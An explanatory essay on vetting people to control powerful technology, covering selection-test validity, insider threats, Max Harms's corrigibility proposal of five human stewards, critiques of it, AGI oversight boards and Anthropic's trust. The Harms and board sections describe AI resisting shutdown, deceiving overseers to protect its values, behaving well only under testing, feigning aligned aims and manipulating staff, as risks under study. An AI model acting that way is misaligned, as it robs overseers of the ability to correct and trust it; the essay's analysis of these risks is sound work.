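# Vetting people for control over powerful technology: criteria, exclusions and the limits of assessment

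## What vetting is and how it can go wrong

Vetting means checking a person before, and sometimes after, an organisation gives them access or authority. Governments vet the people who handle secrets, nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens, and banking regulators vet directors. Some proposals for very powerful AI would place it in the hands of a small chosen group. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) oversees much of the US government's vetting. OPM's *What is personnel vetting and why do people need to be vetted* defines vetting as making sure, both at hiring and throughout their service, that people can be trusted with lives, property, information and missions.

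All these cases raise the question of how anyone would know whom to choose if a few people must control a dangerous technology. Such a person is a steward, someone who controls a powerful technology on behalf of others. Most of what institutions know about vetting comes from appointments to much less powerful positions.

### What a vetter judges

A vetter may have to judge loyalty, competence, character and vulnerability to influence. Loyalty means whose side the candidate is on. Competence is the ability to do the work, even on a bad day. Character includes honesty, self-restraint and how a person treats others when nobody is watching. Vulnerability to influence is how easily an outsider could steer the person through debt, blackmail, flattery or threats. A candidate can easily do well on one of these and badly on another. An honest, able and loyal official whose brother lives under a hostile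 government is still vulnerable to influence, and a devoted official may lack the competence for the job.

American practice combines several of them. The White House's executive order on security clearances, *Access to Classified Information* (1995), allows agencies to clear only people whose history affirmatively shows loyalty, strength of character, honesty, reliability, discretion, sound judgement, and freedom from conflicting allegiances and "potential for coercion". Sound judgement is the closest criterion to competence, and agencies decide separately whether a person is suitable for the job. That separation makes sense for a clearance, but whoever picks a steward has to consider everything together.

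A clearance decision may not be a judgement of character at all. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Core Doctrine* (2021), a statement of principles from the Office of Personnel Management and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, bases trust on conduct, integrity, judgement, loyalty and reliability. But a footnote quotes the Supreme Court's 1988 view that a clearance decision is "only an attempt to predict" future behaviour and does not judge the individual's character. This view spares refused applicants some stigma. It also describes the task correctly, because a vetter is making a forecast, and people can count the errors in forecasts.

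A criterion is a quality that a candidate must show to be chosen. An exclusion is a fact, such as a conviction or a financial stake, that bars a candidate whatever their other qualities. Exclusions are easy to apply, because selectors only have to check whether the fact is on record. Criteria need interpretation, and Lang (2022), in *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, notes that social scientists and officials have struggled for decades to turn words like "trustworthiness" and "character" into valid and fair practices. Lang writes from experience at PERSEREC, a US defence research centre for personnel security. Selectors will therefore be somewhat drawn to exclusions, which anyone can apply and defend, but a clean record is rather weak evidence of what a candidate would do with a great deal of power.

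Most vetting only sets a minimum standard. A clearance office passes everyone who meets it and never has to decide who is best. Choosing a steward means ranking the people who meet the standard, and exclusions can't help with that because all of these candidates have clean records and warm references.

The two jobs may even need different tools. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, discuss the common hope that an unstructured interview will reveal a rare, decisive fact about a candidate, which the psychologist Paul Meehl called a "broken leg". They grant that such interviews could in theory help a selector who cares most about avoiding one kind of mistake, even if that means more errors on routine cases. But they doubt that interviewers can tell decisive facts from false alarms.

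### How a screen errs

The base rate is the share of unsuitable people in the group being screened. If two candidates in a hundred are unsuitable, the base rate is two per cent. A false positive is a suitable person whom the screening rejects or flags, and a false negative is an unsuitable person whom it passes. Validity is how closely a test score tracks the later conduct that the tester wants to predict. A driving test has validity if the people who do well on it go on to have fewer crashes. A test can give the same person the same score every time and still fail to predict their conduct.

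How often each error occurs depends on the test's accuracy, the threshold for failing it and the base rate, according to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). A more accurate test reduces both errors. With a given test, a vetter can only move the threshold, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The base rate matters far more than the other two factors. According to the report's calculations, a lie detector set to catch most spies would flag at least a hundred innocent employees for each spy it caught, because spies are so rare.

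Researchers usually give validity as a correlation, where 0 means the score carries no information and 1 means it predicts perfectly. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives current estimates for common hiring tools. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions, have a validity of .42. The estimates are .31 for integrity tests, .19 for unstructured interviews and .07 for years of job experience.

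If scores and performance both follow bell curves, a validity correlation of .42 means that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen candidates is the better performer about 64 times in 100, compared with about 56 for an unstructured interview and 50 for a coin toss. Combining several tools helps somewhat. But these figures are averages for overall performance in ordinary jobs, not for betrayal or abuse of power, and validity varies considerably between settings. For integrity tests, Sackett and colleagues give a range that goes as low as .05.

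### Why rare trust is hard to predict

Predicting betrayal requires past cases to study, and there are few. Lang compares a little over 200 convicted American spies since the Second World War with more than 20 million people with clearances. That is about one in 100,000, which Lang considers too rare for a valid predictive model. Convictions leave out spies who were never caught, but even ten times as many spies would be only one in 10,000. The warning signs are also ambiguous. In work on testing models of insider threat (harm by people with authorised access), Greitzer (2013) pointed to a large overlap between the observable behaviour of malicious and normal employees.

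Schneier (2013), in *Lessons From the FBI's Insider Threat Program*, reports that Reidy, who spoke about the programme, said the FBI's system for predicting malicious insiders did worse than random. Reidy made the remark with a joke about a groundhog and gave no figures. Reidy probably meant that the system had no useful predictive power, since a system that was reliably worse than random could be made useful by reversing its answers. There is even less evidence about stewards, because hardly anyone has held comparable power and the few who did are not a representative sample.

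Candidates can also prepare for vetting. The criteria for an American clearance are public, and a person who badly wants a post can learn what a good answer sounds like, both in an interview and on a personality test. The National Research Council worried that major security threats would be the people best able to beat a lie detector, because they have a strong incentive to learn how and the resources to do it. Holders of Top Secret clearances could also plan around their reviews, which used to come every five years with weak checks in between. According to Lang, some convicted spies saw the interval as an opportunity, and in certain cases stepped up their espionage, planning to leave government before the next review. Candidates for a post with vast power would have much more reason to prepare than candidates for a clerkship, and a polished candidate may be either sincere or well rehearsed.

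Vetting can also go wrong because vetters observe people in ordinary life but want to know how they would behave with extraordinary power. Predictions can fail even when the test is closer to the situation it is meant to predict. Kahneman (2011), in *Don’t Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, recalled assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Eight strangers, without rank badges, had to get themselves and a long log over a six-foot wall without letting the log touch the wall or the ground. The assessors noted who took charge, who sulked and who gave up, and they felt that they had seen each man's true nature. Reports from the officer school every few months showed that their forecasts were only slightly better than blind guesses.

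Sackett and colleagues found that the tools with the highest validity tend to be specific to the job, either sampling the work directly or asking about past behaviour in similar tasks. This is a problem for anyone choosing a steward, because the work can't be sampled. An employer can ask a welder to weld, but nobody can offer a candidate a trial week in control of a technology that might kill millions, and a simulation would not give the candidate real power.

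People also change after they pass vetting. Of the more than 200 spies in Lang's count, all but one, Ana Montes, appear to have entered government service without any intention of betraying it. Money troubles, grievances or divided loyalties came later. If that is right, the vetters who cleared the others made no mistake, because there was nothing yet to find, and better entry tests would not have helped much. Lang therefore recommends putting more effort into continuous vetting, the automated checking of records after a person has clearance.

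Selectors seldom learn what happens to the people they reject. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains it with the example of a lending company. The company had repayment records only for the borrowers its loan officers approved, so it could not tell whether refusing an applicant had been a mistake. Eva, Norman and Wood (2012), in *Medical School Admission Using the Multiple Mini-Interview*, had the same problem with rejected medical school applicants.

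Hiring researchers study a narrower range of people than those who applied, and they have long tried to correct for this. Sackett and colleagues showed that the usual correction was often too large. Their new estimates, based partly on newer data, lowered the validity of unstructured interviews from .38 to .19. The error had gone unnoticed for about forty years, even though the field had thousands of observable outcomes.

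In 1979 a state medical school in Houston learned by accident how applicants it had rejected would perform. Texas legislators required it to take 50 extra students after it had chosen its class, and it had already rejected all 50, largely because of unstructured interviews. Dana and colleagues report that after medical training and a further year of practice, these students did not differ meaningfully from the others in drop-out, grades, clinical work or honours. This suggests that the interviewers could not rank applicants, but medical applicants are an able group to begin with, so the interviewers might still have been able to spot a disastrous one.

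Without the accident, the faculty would have kept trusting their interviews. Dana and colleagues reproduced that confidence in an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, where 76 students each interviewed another student for twenty minutes and then predicted that student's grades for a term. In one group, the interviewee secretly began using a rule halfway through that made the answers random. Those interviewers were as sure as the others that they had learned something useful. Predictions made after an interview correlated .31 with the real grades, compared with .61 for predictions made from background facts alone. A second study found the same misplaced confidence but did not replicate the loss of accuracy, which remained when the results of the two studies were pooled.

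Feedback alone does not cure overconfidence. Kahneman's assessors received it regularly, felt discouraged for a while, and returned to the obstacle field as certain as before. Kahneman holds that trustworthy intuition needs a regular environment and a good chance to discover one's mistakes. Vetting for rare betrayals offers little of either. Someone who passes and then behaves well for years may have been a good choice, or may simply never have been tempted.

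### From a clerk to a steward

A government can tolerate mediocre screening when it clears clerks, because it fills so many posts that a small advantage in each choice adds up, and because it can limit the damage from any one mistake. The White House order requires agencies to keep the number of cleared people to a minimum, limit each person's access to what the work requires, and withdraw it when the need ends. Agencies must also resolve any doubt against the applicant, which is usually practical for a large employer because it has other applicants.

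Little of this applies to a steward. With only five posts to fill, or one, errors do not average out, and a method that picks the better of two candidates 64 per cent of the time still has a 36 per cent chance of picking the worse. Rejecting people on any doubt does more harm where few are qualified; the National Research Council counted the loss of essential staff, wrongly judged to be risks, as a danger to national security in its own right. It also warned that trusting an imperfect screen can lead an organisation to relax its other defences. OPM and ODNI treat vetting as one of several areas in which the government manages risk. A plan that relies mainly on having chosen the right people has far fewer other safeguards, and could fail if vetting clears a single unsuitable person.

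Continuous vetting also depends on someone being able to act on an alert. A clerk has a supervisor who can do this, but there may be nobody above a steward. The 1995 order excludes the President and Vice President from its definition of an employee, so the clearance rules do not apply to them.

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He recalls in Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?* that he had assumed some check prevented one man from ordering a launch on a whim. The officers who would turn the keys had to meet a psychiatric reliability requirement that did not apply to the president. The Air Force took Hering out of missile training, and he had to leave the service after two years of appeals, according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of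 the Nuclear Age* (2011).

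## The proposal to hand superintelligence to a few wise stewards

A superintelligence would be an AI that outperforms people in every area that matters. In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a plan for building one, called Corrigibility as Singular Target. "Corrigible" means easy to correct. Harms was unusually open about the kind of people the plan would need in charge.

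Harms sees two main dangers, that people could misuse a superintelligence and that its developers could mistakenly give it goals slightly different from the ones they intended. He thinks mistakes are a much greater danger than misuse and designed the plan mainly to prevent them. As a result, the plan increases the risk of misuse, which he accepts is probably its worst flaw.

### An AI that leaves the ethics to its principal

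The principal is the person or group that the AI serves. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Harms explained that a corrigible AI keeps its principal informed, in charge and able to fix the AI's mistakes, even after it has become far more powerful than they are. His counterexample is the enchanted brooms in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keep fetching water after Mickey Mouse orders them to stop.

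Harms proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal. Almost any other goal gives an AI a reason to resist being switched off or altered, because it would then achieve less of that goal. Earlier researchers at MIRI tried to combine a useful goal with willingness to shut down, but the two kept conflicting.

Harms also expects developers to miss whatever target they aim at. An AI with slightly wrong values would defend them, whereas a mostly corrigible AI might help its principal find and fix its remaining faults over time. He admits that the pull of self-preservation could be stronger than this tendency, and nobody has yet settled the question by experiment.

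Corrigibility involves more than obedience. If a principal orders a shutdown while a spy waits in the server room to tamper with the machine, a corrigible AI mentions the spy before shutting down, while a merely obedient one just shuts down. Harms says that a corrigible AI asked for a biological weapon would likewise check repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences, and then build it.

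The AI would still refuse some requests from ordinary users. For example, a company acting as principal could tell its AI not to help customers make weapons, and the AI would comply. But the principal sets these limits and can lift them.

Developers can't also train the AI to be ethical as a precaution without giving up the design. Harms argues that an AI trained to be both corrigible and ethical might learn a crude version of ethics and then deceive its overseers to protect that version. He told 80,000 Hours that the plan involves trusting "the humans to make good wishes". Under some other plans, the AI might refuse to help a tyrant who gained control of it, but under this one it would give a series of warnings and then obey. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on who the principal is.

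### Five people acting by consensus

Harms sets three criteria for the principal: real wisdom, a deep love for humanity and the world, and the strength to resist corruption even with ultimate power. If nobody meets them, he says, people should discard the strategy.

Harms likes to picture a group of perhaps five people, chosen by various governments for being wise, benevolent and stable. The AI would serve the group's consensus rather than any one member's wishes, and courts and other institutions would handle disputes between members. He considers the board of a non-profit with a good record a worse but still plausible choice. He also mentions a supermajority of all humanity, but fears it would be unacceptably foolish compared with a few well-chosen representatives.

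The group would have enormous power. Harms suggests that the group might ask the AI to identify every source of catastrophic risk and find the least invasive remedy for each. In one of his illustrations, tiny airborne machines monitor the world's computers and melt any that someone is using to build a dangerous new AI. In a milder version, the AI writes a guide to building another AI with good values, and the group follows it. He offers these as rough sketches.

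Even the milder version requires the five to judge whether a superintelligence's account of good values is right. Harms said in the interview that philosophers have tried for thousands of years to settle what it means to be good and haven't succeeded, and that people wouldn't know what to ask of a perfectly obedient genie. Wisdom is therefore hard to use as a criterion, because selectors have no agreed answers to judge candidates against.

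Harms lists eight assumptions that must all be true for the strategy to work, including that there is a good principal. He doesn't think it's obvious that they are all true, and this is one of the three he doubts most. The other two are that a corrigible AI is safe to build and that a mostly corrigible AI will become fully corrigible.

Good character may also not be enough. Harms gives perhaps a 25 per cent chance that the AI would have to act faster, or in more complicated ways, than a team of wise operators could check. The AI might also misidentify its principal. In one of his examples, it serves Alice alone when its makers meant it to serve the consensus of Alice and two colleagues. Harms hopes that Alice would order it to shut down for repair. But she would have accidentally gained sole control of a superintelligence, and her colleagues would have no say in whether she gave it up.

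### How Harms would choose them

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, thought that relying on five stewards might make the whole plan fail. Dai didn't trust the world's governments to find five such people, and wasn't sure of being able to name five either. Harms answered that he couldn't name them straight away. He thought he would have a good chance if he had a year, plenty of money and access, and nobody trying to pressure him.

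When Dai asked how he would choose the stewards, Harms said there was no particular trick. He would start with people he already trusted, ask how they would approach the problem, and look for names that several of them gave independently. He would get to know people who were widely considered trustworthy and find out why. He would favour old people who had been under intense pressure and had thrived without changing deeply. They should be able to cooperate and to change their minds when confronted by logic, and they should have little vested interest. He would want them to care about their legacy, their principles and the good of the many. He would also make the group as diverse as he could without lowering the standard, because he trusts agreement among different kinds of people more than groupthink.

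Parts of this proposal improve on ordinary vetting. A long record under pressure is evidence of how a candidate has behaved, and a candidate who built that record before anyone imagined the post can't have built it to impress the selector. But the pressure on a judge or a general usually comes from people who can punish them. A steward of superintelligence might have nobody to fear, and behaving decently in that position could take quite a different ability from behaving decently under threat.

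Independent recommendations are weaker evidence if the people making them know each other, which is likely when the search starts from one man's acquaintances. Harms would judge candidates' motives partly by spending days with them, which is close to an unstructured interview and might raise his confidence more than his accuracy.

Openness to argument is useful in a steward because it lets colleagues correct them. But a clever adviser could easily steer a steward who gives way to every argument they can't answer, and a superintelligence could presumably produce arguments that no human can answer. The selector needs people who respond to good reasons and resist arguments that are merely persuasive. To test for that, the selector must be able to tell the two apart.

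Assessors could exclude people with a vested interest by checking records of who owns shares in an AI company or draws a salary from one. But the appointment itself would create a new interest, because someone who controls a superintelligence has more to lose by giving it up than any shareholder has by selling their shares.

### People may be as hard to verify as machines

Dai pointed out that Harms faced much the same problems as someone trying to ensure that an AI is wise, benevolent and stable. Nobody knows exactly what wisdom is, so nobody can test for it directly. A candidate may behave well during selection and differently in office, just as an AI may behave well in testing and badly in use. AI researchers call this change of conditions distribution shift. They also worry about adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs to make a system misbehave. For a human steward, the equivalent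 might be a bribe, a threat or targeted flattery.

Dai also wanted some way to know, before the group's members had much power, that their benevolence was real and would survive full reflection. A patient and ambitious person could feign benevolence until they no longer needed to, just as researchers fear an AI might act as if it shared its developers' aims.

In some ways, people are harder to test than machines. A developer can copy an AI, run it through thousands of staged situations and examine its internal workings, but a selector can do none of this with a person. However, a selector can talk to a candidate's colleagues and former spouses, review decades of conduct, and draw on a basic psychology they share. There are also historical records of how people behaved when they held great power, but none for superintelligent machines.

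The objection weakens Harms's plan but doesn't defeat it. He moves moral judgement from the AI to people because developers may fail to give an AI good values and may not notice the failure. Selectors may also fail to notice a bad steward, but they don't have to create a good one, since some good people presumably exist already. The plan might also prevent an accidental catastrophe even if the stewards had only average character.

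Dai thought the verdict might change if there were both a way to verify the group's benevolence and an AI that was very good at helping its principals to be wise and stable, for example by being superb at philosophy. Dai suspected that such an AI might have to be less than fully corrigible. It would be shaping the judgement of the only people able to correct it, and they might find it hard to tell whether it was making them wiser or more compliant.

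Harms conceded that he couldn't reliably pick the right people if candidates were doing their best to manipulate, deceive or pressure him. It's hard to imagine a real selection without such candidates. His method might work best in secret, before anyone knew there was a post to compete for, but a secret search by one person would give the public no reason to accept the result.

Harms also said that he doesn't trust governments to agree on anything, especially something so contentious. He thought humanity may have had its chance to form the necessary world government in the twentieth century. He therefore meant the five people chosen by governments as a picture of success, not a forecast. Dai complained that Harms had presented this picture without mentioning his distrust, which could make readers too hopeful. Harms replied that people need a clear idea of success to achieve it. He agreed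 that if there were no acceptable stewards, the plan would be ruled out and the only option left would be to halt research on more capable AI. He recommends a halt anyway, and offers the plan to people who intend to build superintelligence regardless.

These concessions fit poorly with a remark in the original proposal. Harms wrote there that finding suitable representatives, agreeing to trust them and keeping power out of other hands is a colossal task, but a "well-understood problem" that humanity could solve if sufficiently motivated. People do understand the danger of bad rulers, and he may have meant that the problem is well understood compared with aligning an AI, where researchers still dispute what the problem is.

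Societies have little idea how to find incorruptible rulers. Most of their methods, such as elections, courts, term limits and a free press, restrain or replace rulers. These methods are useful because choosing well is so unreliable, but they work only while rulers can't override them, and a group with a superintelligence probably could. Stronger motivation to choose well might not help either, because higher stakes would also make dishonest candidates try harder to be chosen.

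### How many people could anyone trust?

If nearly everyone would use such power well, selectors would not need to be careful. Two contributors to an online forum on AI safety disagreed sharply about whether nearly everyone would. Their exchange is informal, but they break the question into parts that can be compared.

The optimist guessed that 99 per cent of humanity, and about 95 per cent of people in control of advanced AI projects, have more empathy than sadism. The sceptic took the optimist to mean that 90 to 99 per cent of these more empathetic people could also be trusted to control the world. On the sceptic's reading, 89 to 98 per cent of humanity (90 to 99 per cent of the 99 per cent) could be trusted with that control, which the sceptic found bewildering.

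The sceptic guessed that over half of people would be corrupted by such power or are already sadistic, narcissistic, psychopathic or spiteful. The sceptic also guessed that more than half of the rest would cause a disaster despite good intentions. On these guesses, fewer than 25 per cent of people would do well.

Their different estimates of how many people are already harmful account for little of this gap. The sceptic put narcissism at very roughly 6 per cent of people, sadism at 4 per cent and psychopathy at 1 to 10 per cent. Allowing for overlap, perhaps one person in ten has at least one of these traits. If the optimist accepted 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the share of trustworthy people would fall only to between 81 and 89 per cent.

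Most of the disagreement is about what would happen to the other nine in ten. The sceptic estimates that, of every 100 people, over 40 would start out reasonably decent and then be corrupted, and at least another 25 or so would stay decent but make terrible decisions. The optimist expects between one and ten to fail for any such reason. Psychologists have some evidence on how power affects people, but none of it comes from people with power on this scale.

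The optimist appealed to hereditary monarchs, many of whom ruled fairly well although nobody had selected them for virtue. Many others ruled badly, often when a court that cared nothing for commoners drew them into its competition for status. The optimist also expected absolute security to make people less competitive over time, and argued that a ruler could benefit humanity just by instructing the AI to do so, and that plenty of people would enjoy the praise. In a related discussion, a contributor using the same idea of an empathy-sadism balance argued that a ruler's wish to help would need to be only slightly stronger than the wish to harm. The contributor noted that even the most powerful people in history have had to worry about losing power and dying.

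The sceptic thought that a wish for praise was dangerous in itself. A medieval king who wanted to be a hero might have to do some good, but the owner of a superintelligence could rewire everyone's brains to adore them, or create suffering people to rescue. This is some reason to be cautious about Harms's preference for people who care about their legacy. The sceptic also thought that rulers able to alter their own minds might go mad, and that sincere rulers might permanently impose a religion or an ideology and discover too late that it was mistaken.

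The two sides also used different standards. The optimist mostly asked whether a ruler would mean well, while the sceptic also asked whether the ruler would choose well. Harms demands wisdom as well as love, so by his standard the sceptic's question is the relevant one, whatever the right percentage is.

The sceptic and the optimist made similar guesses about how much more common harmful traits are among people who end up running AI projects. The sceptic thought the odds of traits such as psychopathy and narcissism might be about five times as high in this group as in the general public. The optimist's figures, a rise from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, imply roughly the same ratio. Applied to the sceptic's starting figure of one in ten, that ratio would mean that about 36 per cent of those leaders had a harmful trait. If either is right about the direction, choosing stewards from the people already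 in charge is worse than choosing from the general public, at least on this count.

A selector would get very different results depending on which side's guess is right. A fairly good screen might pass 80 per cent of suitable candidates and 20 per cent of unsuitable ones. If 90 per cent of candidates are suitable, about 97 per cent of those who pass will be suitable. If only 25 per cent are, the figure drops to about 57 per cent. Every percentage in the dispute is a guess, because nobody has measured the share of people who could safely control a superintelligence.

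Another contributor to these discussions did not want company chiefs, governments or even the voting public to have control. This contributor, who is bisexual and remembers the 1980s, thought a majority in those years might well have voted to "cure" gay and transgender people by rewriting their minds.

### Criteria for the board of a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives criteria for a more limited job, serving on a board that oversees AI development. In its scenario, the US government has brought the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at every kind of thinking, into a single project. The board would approve or forbid the riskiest steps, such as training a much larger model or using a new one inside the project. Congress would make the board's decisions binding.

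Civilians would lead the board, and its members would be technical experts able to judge a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given setting). Hastings-Woodhouse wants members who understand how AI could escape control or enable catastrophic misuse, and suggests recruiting them from organisations independent of the AI companies. Experience of testing defence technology would also count. The criteria are mainly about competence and independence, and don't include love for humanity.

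The closest model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The President appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By law they must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. This divides the choice among several institutions, whereas Harms's year-long search would depend on his own judgement.

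Expertise in AI risk is much harder to certify, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges. A survey of 111 AI experts found that most had never heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, so a long list of publications on machine learning is weak evidence of this expertise. It also found that familiarity with these concepts strongly predicted how serious people thought the risks were. A selector who requires this knowledge will therefore tend to appoint people who are already worried. They may be worried because they know more, but critics could reasonably say that using this criterion settles the board's opinions in advance.

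Hastings-Woodhouse also wants experts to sit on the AGI board as full members, so that they have actual authority. In 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the US President on nuclear energy, took advice from a panel of four physicists, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. Many other scientists disagreed with the panel about using the bomb on Japan.

A board of this kind depends less on the character of its members than Harms's plan does, because it would, as far as possible, rule only on technical safety and leave the strategic use of AI to others. A corrupt member could approve a dangerous system or block a safe one, but couldn't order the AI to do anything. The board could require a supermajority for the least reversible decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that safety and strategy overlap in practice, and largely sets aside the danger that the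 project as a whole would concentrate power. Whoever directed the AI would still need vetting, and the criteria for board members don't cover them.

Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests that the project appoint someone to carry out emergency orders to pause training. That person would have no contact with the AI while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. This protects the decision without anyone having to find a person who can't be manipulated. Harms's stewards couldn't use this protection, because their job is to talk to the AI.

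Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Harms at MIRI, has set out standards for AI projects, including a trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good. He thinks nobody could create a single global project that met them, because it would end up answering to politicians such as Trump or Putin, or to the UN Security Council. On this view, people shouldn't try to create one, since it would only add a more dangerous competitor.

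Harms hasn't settled who the principal should be. He told 80,000 Hours that today's AI systems serve an unclear mixture of company, user and humanity, and that a workable plan must name one principal, but he gave no new method for choosing one. When the interviewer said such a plan would need a lot of thought about how to prevent a human power grab, Harms agreed that both problems need solving. In his novel *Red Heart*, a secret Chinese government project builds a corrigible AI to serve China.

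In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. That principle doesn't specify which humans, so both Harms's five stewards and a dictator with a corrigible superintelligence would satisfy it.

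## How AI companies choose trustees and directors

Anthropic and OpenAI have already had to choose people to hold some of this control. Both companies say they develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and both give a small group of people legal power to hold the company to that purpose. These people have much less power than Harms's five stewards would have.

### What the law asks of a fiduciary

Trustees, company directors and lawyers are all fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act for someone else's benefit. Courts hold them to two main duties. The duty of care requires them to make decisions attentively and with enough information. The duty of loyalty forbids them to profit from their position at the expense of whoever they serve. The rules on conflicts of interest can be very strict. For example, a trustee who buys property from the trust may have to give it back even after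 paying a fair price.

Courts usually judge fiduciaries by their interests and conduct rather than their character. A judge can find out who owned what, who came to the meeting and which papers they read, but has no reliable way to find out whether a trustee is wise. Strict conflict rules also reduce temptation, so they work on people of average honesty. And because courts mostly deal with past events, they mostly avoid the forecasting that makes vetting difficult.

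Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that a court would uphold a balancing decision if the director was informed and disinterested, and if at least one person of ordinary, sound judgement might have approved it. A timid or foolish director could easily pass this test, and OpenAI's directors would owe no damages even if they failed it, unless they had a personal conflict of interest. The public can't sue, because the directors owe their legal duties only to the company and its stockholders.

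Courts can do more to enforce a purpose when it is easy to measure. The trustees who control the Hershey chocolate company have to keep funding a school, and an accountant can check whether they do. Nobody has a comparable measure for the benefit of humanity, so much depends on who picks the trustees and directors.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The Trust has places for five trustees, who hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. At first they could fill one of the board's five seats, and the number they could fill grew with time and with the money Anthropic raised. By April 2026 the board had seven members, four of them in seats the Trust controlled.

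Even then, the Trust's majority had limits. Fried and Reiter found that certain decisions needed the agreement of either 61 per cent of the directors, which is more than four out of seven, or a particular director whom investors had elected. Anthropic has not published the agreement that lists those decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees also can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to act through the directors.

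Anthropic's board chose the original five trustees, who would later be able to replace most of the board. According to Anthropic, the search and interviews took a year, about as long as Harms thought he would need to find his five. The board looked for thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks, benefits and likely course. These criteria require much more than a clean record. But Anthropic did not explain how its interviewers recognised strong character, and interviews are a weak way to judge it unless they are carefully structured.

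Sitting trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect new ones. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the rules as the company's outside lawyers, describe them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about each appointment and consider their views, but the trustees decide. Terms last one year so that trustees regularly reassess each other. This makes it easy to drop a poor trustee, but a difficult one also needs colleagues' support every year.

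Trustees own no shares in Anthropic and receive none of its profits. The company pays them only for their time and service. They can ask for any information they reasonably need, although the company may withhold some, for example to protect customers' secrets.

### What a career record can show

In July 2026 the Trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the economist who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. The Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, said that Bernanke had guided the country through the financial crisis with "expertise, independence, and sound judgment", and that the Trust looks for the same qualities in all its trustees. As evidence, Anthropic cited his decades as an academic economist, his research on the Great Depression, his time running the central bank and his Nobel Prize.

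That record is strong evidence of expertise in economics, and Anthropic wants his help with the economic effects of AI. It is weaker evidence that he could tell whether a new model was dangerous.

Bernanke's judgement is harder to assess. He made decisions under extreme pressure, which is the kind of history Harms would look for. But he faced only one crisis on that scale, so a selector can't easily separate skill from luck, and economists still argue about how well the Federal Reserve anticipated and handled it.

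His independence at the Federal Reserve may not carry over either. He had a fixed term there, and the law made him hard to dismiss. As a trustee he will need his colleagues' votes after a year.

Anthropic's announcement describes no interview, exercise or scoring scheme for testing judgement or independence. The trustees may well have asked searching questions in private, and distinguished candidates might refuse to be examined in public. But outsiders can assess only a candidate's career. No regulator approves Anthropic's trustees either, as one might have to for a senior post at a bank.

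The Trust's choice of directors seems to follow the same pattern. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in 2026, Anthropic stressed that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. This is quite good evidence, because a drug company also has to bring powerful products to the public safely. But drug companies work under a regulator that can refuse approval, while AI companies mostly decide for themselves when a product is safe.

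The trustees' backgrounds have changed a great deal since 2023:

| Trustee | Background on joining | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of a global health charity | 2023 | |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of a charity working on global poverty | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of a charity in the effective altruism movement | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | 2023 | December 2023 |
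| Paul Christiano | Founder of an AI safety research group | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of a national security think tank | 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former judge and head of a foreign policy think tank | January 2026 | Later in 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former head of the US central bank | July 2026 | |

Christiano was the only trustee whose career was in technical AI safety research. Since he left, the Trust has mostly recruited people who have held senior posts in or around government. When Fontaine joined, Anthropic said that AI would affect everything from global health to international security and democratic institutions, and that the Trust's membership reflected this.

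That is a reasonable aim, and it makes the group less likely to share a single outlook. But trustees without technical training have to rely on others to explain how dangerous a model is, and the people who know most about Anthropic's models work for Anthropic. Replacing these trustees with safety researchers would reduce that reliance, but specialists in AI risk tend to be worried about it before they join, which is the problem Hastings-Woodhouse found with expert boards.

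### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic's stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic has not published the size of that majority or the full trust agreement. Critics argue that the stockholders' ability to make these changes could leave the Trust powerless in practice, because trustees may never use their powers if they expect to lose them for doing so. Some also suspect that Anthropic would have published the terms if they were reassuring.

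Anthropic answers that the Trust is an experiment, and that people rarely get experiments right at the first attempt. The required majority rises as the Trust gains power, so the arrangement becomes harder to undo as the stakes grow. In 2024 the company also said that Amazon and Google, two of its biggest backers, held no voting shares and so could not vote on an override. This is a fair case for having some kind of override, but it doesn't explain why the terms should be secret.

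Fried and Reiter defend the override on different grounds. They know of only three companies that have taken investors' money while letting self-appointed guardians of a mission overrule those investors: Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission and choose their own successors.

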